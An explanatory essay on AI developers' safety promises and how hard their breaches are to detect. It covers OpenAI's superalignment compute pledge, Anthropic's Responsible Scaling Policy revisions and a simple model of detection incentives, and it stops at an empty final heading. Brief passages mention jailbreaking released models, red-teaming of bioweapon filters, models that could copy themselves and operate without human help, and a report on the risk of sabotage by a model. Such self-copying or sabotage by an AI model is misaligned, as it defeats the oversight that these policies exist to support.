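# Why AI Developers Make Safety Promises Whose Breach Is Hard to Detect

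## Safety promises and what counts as a detectable breach

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made public promises about safety since 2023. A promise, or commitment, is a public statement that a developer will do something or refrain from doing it. For example, a developer might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to protect it from theft. Many of these promises are now in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will test for and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers write these policies themselves and hold most of the information about whether they follow them, so a promise's value to the public depends heavily on whether outsiders could notice a breach.

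### How developers came to publish safety frameworks

In July 2023 several developers, including OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to publish a report on each significant new model they released to the public. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any already available, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

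In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the safety framework as a separate kind of document, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had a framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

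California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union has a code of practice on the same subject. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five of the leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

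The usual building block of a framework is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will delay release or further development until protections Y are in place. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them.

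One attraction of this form is that people who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do. But it is hard to tell whether a model has reached that point. A direct test would ask novices to build and release a real weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group working without it, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers therefore use substitutes, most often sets of questions that are easier than the real task, reasoning that a model which fails them is still far from the tripwire. However, weak testing can miss abilities that better prompting or extra tools would have revealed. Whether a model has crossed the tripwire is thus a judgement about test results, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion has little evidence for checking it.

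### Detectable and verifiable breaches

A breach condition is the set of facts that would show a developer has broken a commitment. A breach is detectable if someone outside the company has a real chance of noticing it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to a third party such as a court, a regulator or an auditor. Contract economists make much the same distinction between what the parties to a deal can observe and what they can prove to a judge.

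Whether a breach can be detected is a separate question from whether it can be proved. An employee who tells a reporter that her company skipped a safety test makes the breach detectable, though an anonymous account may prove little in court. A company's server logs might prove that it skipped the test, but nobody outside has any reason to ask for them. If breaches stay hidden for long enough, the result may be what sociologists call decoupling, a lasting gap between the rules an organisation displays and what it does.

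To check a promise, an outsider needs to know what act the developer promised, what event triggers the duty, when the deadline falls, what evidence outsiders can see, and who decides whether the developer complied.

A process promise commits a developer to a procedure, such as running a test or publishing a report, while an outcome promise commits it to a result, such as a level of risk or security. Promises often combine the trigger and the deadline in a checkpoint, a review that must take place before the developer trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. Everyone can see a public release, but hardly anyone outside the company can see when its own engineers start using a model.

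Evidence of a breach depends largely on what the developer discloses. In theory, this problem can solve itself through unravelling, in which outsiders come to treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst companies disclose. This requires outsiders to know, at least, that the company has something to disclose. The developer also often judges for itself whether it has kept its promise, which is called self-assessed compliance.

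### A report by a date, and "adequate" safeguards

The Seoul promise to publish a framework does well on all five counts. The required act is publication, the duty begins with signing the agreement, the deadline is the French summit, the evidence is a document on a website, and any reader can check whether it exists. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, names six organisations that had agreed to the commitments but not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR could compile this list without leaks or inside access. It is less clear whether IBM and Samsung kept the promise, because that depends on what counts as a safety framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

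Small changes in wording can make a promise to publish much harder to enforce. The White House commitments call for a report only when a developer makes a "significant" public release of a model that is overall more powerful than the existing frontier, and they set no deadline. A developer that releases a model without a report can say that the model was out of scope or that the report is on its way, so outsiders may be unable to show a breach even when they can see that the report is missing.

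A promise of adequate safeguards leaves it uncertain what the developer has promised to do. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpts, bars the release of models with "High" capability until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". Amazon's commits the development team to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. OpenAI's timing is clear, since the safeguards must come before release. But the developer interprets its own evaluations to decide whether the requirement applies, and neither phrase identifies a safeguard whose absence would establish a breach.

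Outsiders can gather one kind of evidence by attacking a released model. The British government's AI safety institute, for instance, showed how easily users could "jailbreak" the models available at the time, meaning use prompts to get around their restrictions. A successful jailbreak shows that some risk remains, but not that the risk exceeds what "sufficiently minimized" allows, and the developer sets that limit.

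Developers can have good reasons for making vague commitments. Microsoft argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds leave flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing, and a company that named exact safeguards in 2023 might now be maintaining obsolete ones to keep its word. But vague commitments also make it harder to hold a company to account. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its promises.

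### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Safety promises can be vague even when they include a number, as OpenAI's best-known one did. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The company promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on this problem over four years. Compute is processing power, in practice time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

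The announcement did not state how much compute OpenAI had secured, or whether "secured" included chips on order. It promised no reports and named nobody to verify compliance. It also did not specify how the compute would be spread over the four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a *Fortune* investigation, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year. Providing 20% each year would require four times as much compute as providing 5%.

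Kahn's article appeared in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn reported that it drew a far smaller amount from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed each quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said access worsened after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

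A shortfall from 20% is damning if OpenAI promised that share every year, but proves little if it promised a total of 20% by the end of the four years. The article came out about ten and a half months into that period. If OpenAI had spread the total evenly, it would by then have delivered a little over 4% of the July 2023 compute. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because they suggest that nobody was carrying out a plan to reach 20%. Even so, OpenAI could refuse compute in 2024 and still supply it before the four years end in July 2027.

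The recipient of the compute was also disputed. On 22 July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Their question omitted the promise's words "secured to date", which matter a great deal because a fifth of the 2023 total becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company buys more chips. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise, NDTV (2024) reported, and Altman posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". NDTV's report gave no figure for the compute used so far.

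The original announcement partly supports Altman's version, since OpenAI said there that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the pledge was about aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Counting all of the company's safety work towards the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep.

Access to a developer's accounts would solve only part of this problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that compute is easy to detect and count, and that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research, which aims to make models more powerful, is harder, and honest safety research can also advance capabilities. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73%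 of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure reveals a good deal about the company's priorities, but not how much of its research was for safety. An auditor of OpenAI's pledge would need the total compute, the usage records and an agreed rule for deciding which projects count as safety research.

Outsiders learned what they know about the pledge from people who took a risk by talking. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company, though Altman said that it had never enforced the clause and that he had been unaware of it. Outsiders could detect the suspected breach because several insiders spoke anyway, but they could not verify it without the company's accounts and an agreed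 meaning for the 20%.

### The developer's choice

In all three cases, the promise's wording and the company's disclosures determined how much an outsider could find out. The developer largely controls both. The Midas Project tracks changes to these policies, and its analysis *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* repeats the common complaint that companies judge their own compliance, adding that they also write the standards. Companies can also revise those standards, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

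Governments have somewhat narrowed developers' choice of what to promise. They helped set the Seoul deadline, and the European code calls for risk tiers that are "measurable". California's law requires developers to comply with a framework, but each developer must describe its own approach to thresholds, so developers still write much of the promise that the law enforces.

The developer largely chooses the five parts of its breach conditions, and so how easily outsiders can detect a breach. This doesn't establish motive, since a company may leave a part blank through haste as easily as by design. But OpenAI could have kept the same 20% and given an outside accountant the July 2023 total in confidence, along with a minimum for each year and a list of the projects that counted. The accountant could then have published each July whether OpenAI had met the minimum.

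## Why a developer may prefer a promise that outsiders cannot check

Hiring an accountant to check the 20% pledge would have cost OpenAI very little. But the accountant would have made any shortfall public, and a company that isn't sure it will keep a promise has reason to avoid that. A small model shows when a developer benefits from making the less checkable promise, and why a company that fully intends to keep its word might make the same choice.

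### The basic model

Suppose a developer makes a safety promise and gains reputation worth R, perhaps through easier hiring or friendlier regulators. Keeping the promise costs c, in staff time, computing power or delayed products. If the developer breaks the promise, outsiders detect the breach with probability q, and if they detect it, the developer loses L. R, c and L are in the same units, such as millions of dollars.

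A developer that keeps its promise nets R − c, and one that breaks it can expect R − qL. So it keeps the promise only if

qL ≥ c,

meaning that the expected loss from a breach is at least as large as the cost of compliance. R drops out because the developer collects it either way. People give credit for a promise when they hear it, before they can know whether the developer will keep it.

Suppose a promise earns the developer R = 10, keeping it costs c = 6, and being caught breaking it costs L = 20. Under a weak check, which catches a breach with probability q = 0.2, breaking the promise costs 4 on average, so the developer breaks it and nets 6. Under a strong check, with q = 0.5, a breach would cost 10 on average, so the developer complies and nets 4. A developer that can choose the check therefore picks the weak one and breaks the promise, netting 2 more than it would under the strong check.

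The developer switches from breaking to keeping the promise at q = c/L = 0.3. Below that point, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of detection lowers its payoff by 2. Above it, its payoff stays at 4. So if both versions of the promise earn the same reputation, a stronger check never leaves this developer better off. It would like q to be zero but can't fully control it, since employees may talk to reporters whatever the promise says.

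The developer's choice also depends on the size of L. If L were 5, the developer would break the promise even if outsiders were certain to find out. How long evidence survives matters too. If outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a breach in each of two years, their chance of discovering it over both years is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The expected loss is then 7.2, which is enough to make the developer comply. A developer can therefore lower q by keeping poor records as well as by writing a vague promise.

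Several formal models of AI development do not let the developer choose q. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of an AI race, a developer that ignores safety precautions faces a fixed probability of exposure at each step, and exposure wipes out its payoff for that round. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide how often to monitor a developer they deal with repeatedly, while *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers' claims. In all three, the developer chooses how safely to behave but not how easily others can catch it. These models fit voluntary promises poorly because developers write the terms of those promises themselves, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also points out.

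### How trusting the audience has to be

The developer does better with the weakly checked promise in this example because that promise earns the full 10. An audience that knew the developer's costs would expect it to break that promise and would give it no credit. Suppose only a share s of the audience is trusting, and the rest ignore any promise they can't check. The weakly checked promise then earns 10s, and breaking it nets 10s − 4. The strongly checked promise still nets 4, so the developer does better with the weakly checked one only if s is above 0.8.

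That threshold assumes that L stays at 20. But L might shrink as the trusting share falls, because sceptics who never trusted the company have less credit to withdraw when it disappoints them. If L is 20s, breaking the weak promise yields a net 10s − 4s = 6s, and the company is better off with the weak check once s exceeds two-thirds.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post about the 2024 pledges, gives one observer's impression that public discussion mostly distinguished companies with safety plans from those without, and that people paid almost no attention to what was in the frameworks or whether companies followed them. If that was right, the audience was mostly trusting in 2024, and s was high. Specialists have since become harder to please, now that METR and the Future of Life Institute compare the documents line by line. But much of a developer's reputation depends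 on customers and politicians who may never read those comparisons.

Trust can also rise and fall with developers' behaviour. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates populations of AI creators, who make either safe or unsafe products, and users, who decide whether to adopt them. Safe products cost more to make. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news source that is no better than a coin flip, or pay for a careful source that is usually right. Over time, both populations copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

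The simulations often cycled. Users paid for careful reporting, which made safe products profitable. Once most products were safe, users could save money by adopting everything without checking. Unsafe creators then exploited them until careful reporting became worth paying for again. In some runs, cooperation collapsed. With one set of costs, a population kept cycling if half its creators made safe products at the start, but one that started at 45% ended with only unsafe products and no users willing to adopt them. In a wider sweep of more than a million starting points, 38.6% ended in that kind of collapse.

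In the small model, a run of kept promises raises s, and a high s makes the weak check attractive again. However, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues restrict their model to harms that fall on the product's user, who can avoid them by not using it. People who would suffer from a catastrophic misuse of AI have no such option, so the part of the cycle in which users stop using the product may be much weaker for the promises in safety frameworks.

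### Why an honest developer may want a weak check

If keeping the promise costs a developer only 2, it keeps the promise even under the weak check, because a breach would cost it 4 on average. It nets 8. It also keeps the promise under the strong check, and again nets 8 if that check never makes mistakes.

But checks make mistakes. If the strong check wrongly blames a compliant developer 15% of the time, and blame brings the usual loss of 20, that developer loses 3 on average. It now nets 5 under the strong check and 8 under the weak one, assuming the weak check produces no false alarms. If it produced some, the gap would be smaller.

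| Cost of keeping the promise | Weak check (q = 0.2) | Strong check (q = 0.5), no false alarms | Strong check, 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 6 | 6 (breaks promise) | 4 (keeps promise) | 1 (keeps promise) |
| c = 2 | 8 (keeps promise) | 8 (keeps promise) | 5 (keeps promise) |

OpenAI's pledge shows how a false alarm could happen. If the company had planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, an auditor who checked each year for equal instalments would have reported a breach in the first year.

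Security promises carry a similar risk. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight commitments that the first of them made in 2023. On protecting model weights, the average score was 23%, and ten companies got zero. Some of the ten may have neglected security, while others may have good defences that they don't describe in public because a description could help a thief. An outside grader can't easily tell which. The study recommends fitting future commitments to companies' roles, defining them clearly, and adding ways for the public to verify them.

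False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. If a check produces a false alarm against an innocent firm with probability f, a developer gains from keeping its promise only when (q − f)L ≥ c, because it may be blamed even if it complies. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.15, the left-hand side is 7, so the developer with costs of 6 still complies. If f rises to 0.25, the left-hand side falls to 5 and the same developer breaks its promise, although the check detects as many breaches as before.

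Similarly, in the simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, a news source that is right 90% of the time about unsafe creators is also wrong 10% of the time about safe ones. If every user follows such a source, a creator does better with a safe product only when the extra cost of safety is less than (2 × 0.9 − 1) times its benefit from adoption. With the simulations' usual benefit of 0.4, this limit is 0.32. With a source that is right 70% of the time, it drops to 0.16.

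So a developer's preference for a weak check is only modest evidence of bad faith. In the table, a developer that plans to break its promise gains 5 by avoiding the error-prone strong check, but an honest one also gains 3. If the strong check made no errors, the honest developer would net 8 under either check and have no reason to object, while the dishonest one would still prefer the weak check by 2. An outsider who suspects a company of using the risk of false accusations as an excuse could therefore offer it a more accurate check and see whether it accepts.

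Another remedy is to reduce the penalty for honest mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbour rules, which give a company lighter penalties or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. Suppose the 15% represents accidental breaches, such as a missed testing deadline, and a safe harbour cuts the loss from a breach from 20 to 5. The honest developer then loses 0.75 on average and nets 7.25, so it has little reason to avoid the strong check. A safe harbour helps less if the company has done nothing wrong, because it has no violation to report.

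### When a strong check pays

A developer gains from a stronger check if the check earns it enough extra reputation. With an accurate check, the developer with costs of 6 needs more than 2 in extra reputation. The honest developer facing 15% false alarms needs more than 3. One important partner could provide that much, such as a government agency that will share classified threat information only with a company whose security it can inspect. The forum post *AI companies commitments* similarly argues that companies should show they are keeping their promises, so that they get credit and encourage others to follow.

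A strong check can also be a signal. The textbook chapter *Signalling* presents the standard example, a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. In this model, education doesn't make workers more productive, but it can still show employers which workers are able, provided that less able workers find it harder to get. A strong check can work the same way because it is a greater burden on a developer that would otherwise have broken its promise.

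Suppose that 60% of the audience is trusting and the strong check has a 15% rate of false alarms. The developer with costs of 2 chooses the strong check, because it nets 5 that way and 4 under the weak one. The developer with costs of 6 chooses the weak check, because it nets 2 that way and 1 under the strong one. Sceptics are then right to believe the first developer and ignore the second. The developers choose differently whenever s is between 0.5 and 0.7. Above that range both choose the weak check, and below it both choose the strong one, so sceptics cannot infer their costs from the choice. The public may still like it best when both choose the strong check, since both developers then keep their promises.

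Strong checks matter more as the rewards for a false promise grow. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models online sellers who can grade their own goods, get an outside certificate or make no claim about quality. The penalty for a false grade depends on the seller's reputation and doesn't rise with the value of the item. For cheap items, good sellers can therefore distinguish themselves by self-grading. Above a certain value this stops working, and either good sellers turn to the certifier or some bad sellers start grading their own goods too.

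The same thing happens in the small model with a developer that can't keep its promise. Under the weak check it expects to lose 4 by promising, so it stays silent if the promise would earn 3 and makes it if the promise would earn 10. A developer's own word is therefore less convincing when more money or influence is at stake, unless the loss from getting caught grows too. The result about certificates assumes that bad sellers can't get one at any price, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may not face a barrier that strict.

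A developer can also make a strong check easier to bear by promising less. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause unilaterally if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The new version requires risk reports that also cover models the company uses only internally, and it moves towards external review. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change he led at Anthropic, Karnofsky (2026) argues that honest reports are easier to write when certain findings no longer trigger excessive penalties that the company imposed on itself. In the model, a developer that cuts c from 6 to 2 no longer has anything to fear from an accurate strong check. The public then gets better evidence of whether the developer keeps its promise, but the developer has promised less.

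### Gaps that help both sides of a contract

Economists have traditionally explained gaps in contracts by the cost of writing long ones, or by people's limited ability to think through every case. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that a gap can be part of the best possible contract. They show that when some of the parties' actions are unverifiable, it is often optimal to leave other, verifiable actions unspecified too, and they work out when this holds.

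Discretion lets one party respond to behaviour it can see but can't prove. Suppose a developer lends an unreleased model to a government testing institute. The developer can tell whether the institute handles the model carefully, but it couldn't prove carelessness in court. For the institute, the effort of being careful is as bad as losing 2 units of benefit, and a second month of access is worth 3. If the contract guarantees two months, the institute gains 2 by being careless. If the contract leaves the second month to the developer's discretion, the developer can withhold it in response to carelessness. The institute would then gain 2 but lose 3, so it takes care. An outsider who read the contract might wonder why the developer had refused to guarantee the second month, since that promise would have been easy to check.

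This argument works well for agreements between a developer and its evaluators but is much weaker for promises to the public. In the example, the developer has discretion and can see what the institute does, so it can reward care. A vague public promise also gives the developer discretion, but the conduct at issue is now its own, which nobody else can see. The public gains no way to respond to bad behaviour. The developer also drafts the promise alone, so nothing ensures that a gap which suits the developer suits anyone else.

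Spier's *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (1992) models a principal that knows something about itself that the agent doesn't. Spier proves that if contracts are costly to draft, enforce or verify, this private information leads to more gaps in the contract than there would be if the agent knew it too. Leaving out a term can then signal what the principal knows about itself.

Asking for a clause may suggest that you expect to need it. A developer with excellent security might leave out any plan for responding to a theft of its model weights, because the plan would take effort to write and could make readers think a theft was likely. Since a developer with poor security has more use for such a plan, and so more reason to write one, leaving it out could be a sign of good security.

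A missing check is different, because it most benefits a developer that intends to break its promise. Outsiders who know this should treat the gap as a bad sign, which is how unravelling starts. But an honest developer also gains from the gap, because it avoids the false alarms in the table, and this limits how bad a sign the gap is. Outsiders therefore have to ask which kind of company would lose most by filling it. For a theft plan this may be the secure company, but for an audit it is probably the company with something to hide.

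### Competitors, staff and internal discipline

The small model has only one developer, but in reality what a developer gives up by keeping a promise depends on what its competitors do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through a period in which AI takes over more and more of AI research. Each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the paper's illustrative scenario, which is not a forecast, the racing developers get through the period in 18 months. A common limit on how much computing power each may use to make its models more capable would stretch it to 69 months. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so it gives up some of its chance of winning and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit.

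Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, which should make some breaches easier for outsiders to detect. But it sets no penalties, so L depends on reputation alone, and it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan finds that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up, but that the audits could reduce risk by increasing safety effort. Companies can therefore accept stronger checks on what they promise while leaving out the restraint that would hurt them most.

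Competition can also make strong checks more valuable. A developer may want its rivals to believe that it has slowed down so that they will slow down too, but they have every reason to be sceptical. Gan cites a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make such mutual restraint harder to sustain. A conditional promise, such as "we will wait if the others wait", only works if each company can see what the others are doing. Karnofsky doubts that such visibility would be enough at present, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity.

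Staff are another audience, and they often know far more than the public, so the same promise might have a q of 0.2 for newspaper readers and 0.8 for the company's engineers. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. If the critics are right, part of R came from people who chose to work at Anthropic or support it because of the policy. Part of L could come from the same people, who may resign over a breach that the public never hears about.

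Companies may also make promises to discipline themselves. According to Karnofsky, one of the main aims in 2023 was to get developers to work urgently on protections by making it embarrassing to fall short of a standard they had set in public. He credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed help from many teams with other priorities, including those that handled customers' complaints when the filters blocked harmless requests, and a published goal made that help easier to get. Karnofsky is well placed to know this but is not neutral, and he says he is unsure whether this particular goal deserved all the effort.

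The model can include this benefit as an amount B that the developer gains only by keeping its promise. The developer now complies if qL + B ≥ c. With B = 3, the developer with costs of 6 keeps its promise even under the weak check, since 4 + 3 is more than 6. So a promise that outsiders can barely check may still change what a company does.

This works less well when the goal is out of reach. The earlier version of Anthropic's policy appeared to require protection against state-backed thieves once models became capable enough, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years without something like a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached the threshold, because doing so would trigger very burdensome measures. Karnofsky felt that pressure himself,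 though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. He expects such commitments to have little effect on companies that made them mainly to look good, and he thinks those companies will drop them once keeping them starts to hurt.

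## Promising a procedure instead of a result

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it replaced several promises to achieve a result with promises to follow a procedure. A company that follows the procedure has kept its promise even if the result is bad.

A promise to follow a procedure can be harder to check than a promise of a result. Many procedures happen out of public view. Anthropic, for example, promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of its employees, but outsiders can't count how many employees see them. Some results are easy to observe. If a developer promised that its released model would refuse every request on a published list, anyone with an account could try the list. Procedures can look easier to check because the usual comparison is between publishing a report, which anyone can see, and keeping risk low, which few people can judge.

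With most process promises, outsiders can't easily see how well the developer carried out the process. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 review of where it had fallen short in the first year. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. An outsider could identify a late test from its completion date, but would have needed the company's testing records to discover the missing techniques.

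### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would make its weights hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal. It would release the model only if thorough red-teaming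 found no risk of catastrophe. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic contrasted this standard with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", so the company knew the difference between promising a procedure and promising a result.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, required the company to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. If Anthropic then lacked the ASL-3 safeguards, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

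By then the promise had an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In a 2023 footnote on how to measure risk, the company had written that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

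### What the 2026 versions require

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements by itself. Anthropic could have defined the unfinished upper levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

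The clearest example of the change concerns models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Under version 2.2, such a model required at least enough security to stop hostile states from stealing its weights. Anthropic now recommends roughly that standard to the industry. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of its AI development and use AI to search them for problems, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its red-teaming. A company could do all of this and still have weights that a state could steal.

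Some promises of results remain. For example, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

The main new duty is to publish Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest revision, in force since 8 July, requires one every three to six months. Each report must address the covered models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it. It must also discuss missed safety goals and notable changes in safeguards since the previous report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks competitors create anyway, it must compare itself with those competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. External review is required only in limited circumstances.

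When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to the description or to track and report notable changes. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. So weakening a safeguard isn't necessarily a breach if a later report mentions the change.

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, not "hard commitments". It will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it has failed to reach it. Some goals are procedures, such as launching the security research projects. According to the update log, Anthropic had launched them by 2 April and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project doesn't improve security, although meeting the new goals may.

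Other goals specify a result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of finding ways past the company's chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings on the biological filters with those from bounties held between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

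The policy also retains a narrower promise to delay. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This duty lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

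### The old and new clauses compared

The five parts of a breach condition show how much an outsider could check in each case.

| | Pause clause (May 2025) | Risk Report clause (July 2026) | Roadmap goal on red-teaming | Delay clause for a leader (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Pause training; withdraw the model or delete its weights if temporary measures fail | Publish a report on specified topics | Match or beat the bug bounty's findings | Delay development and release |
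| Trigger | Anthropic can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and lacks the safeguards | The passage of time | None needed | Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model |
| Deadline | Promptly, with temporary measures allowed | Six months after the last report | 1 January 2027 | Until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Evidence outsiders can see | Summaries of test reports; the released model | The report, with redactions | Anthropic's account of its comparison | Very little |
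| Who decides | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Any reader, as to publication; Anthropic, as to content | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The Risk Report clause is by far the easiest to check. If no report appears for seven months, everyone can see that Anthropic has broken its promise. Outsiders could not have seen the finding that triggered the duty to pause under the pause clause, and in most cases they could not have seen whether training had stopped. But the report clause, unlike the pause clause, sets no limit on danger. Anthropic could keep its promise by publishing a punctual and thorough report concluding that its models were very dangerous.

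The old clause was also somewhat easier to enforce than its hidden trigger suggests, because Anthropic had to show that a model was safe, rather than critics having to show that it was dangerous. The company sometimes came close to admitting that it couldn't. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised.

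### Karnofsky's defence

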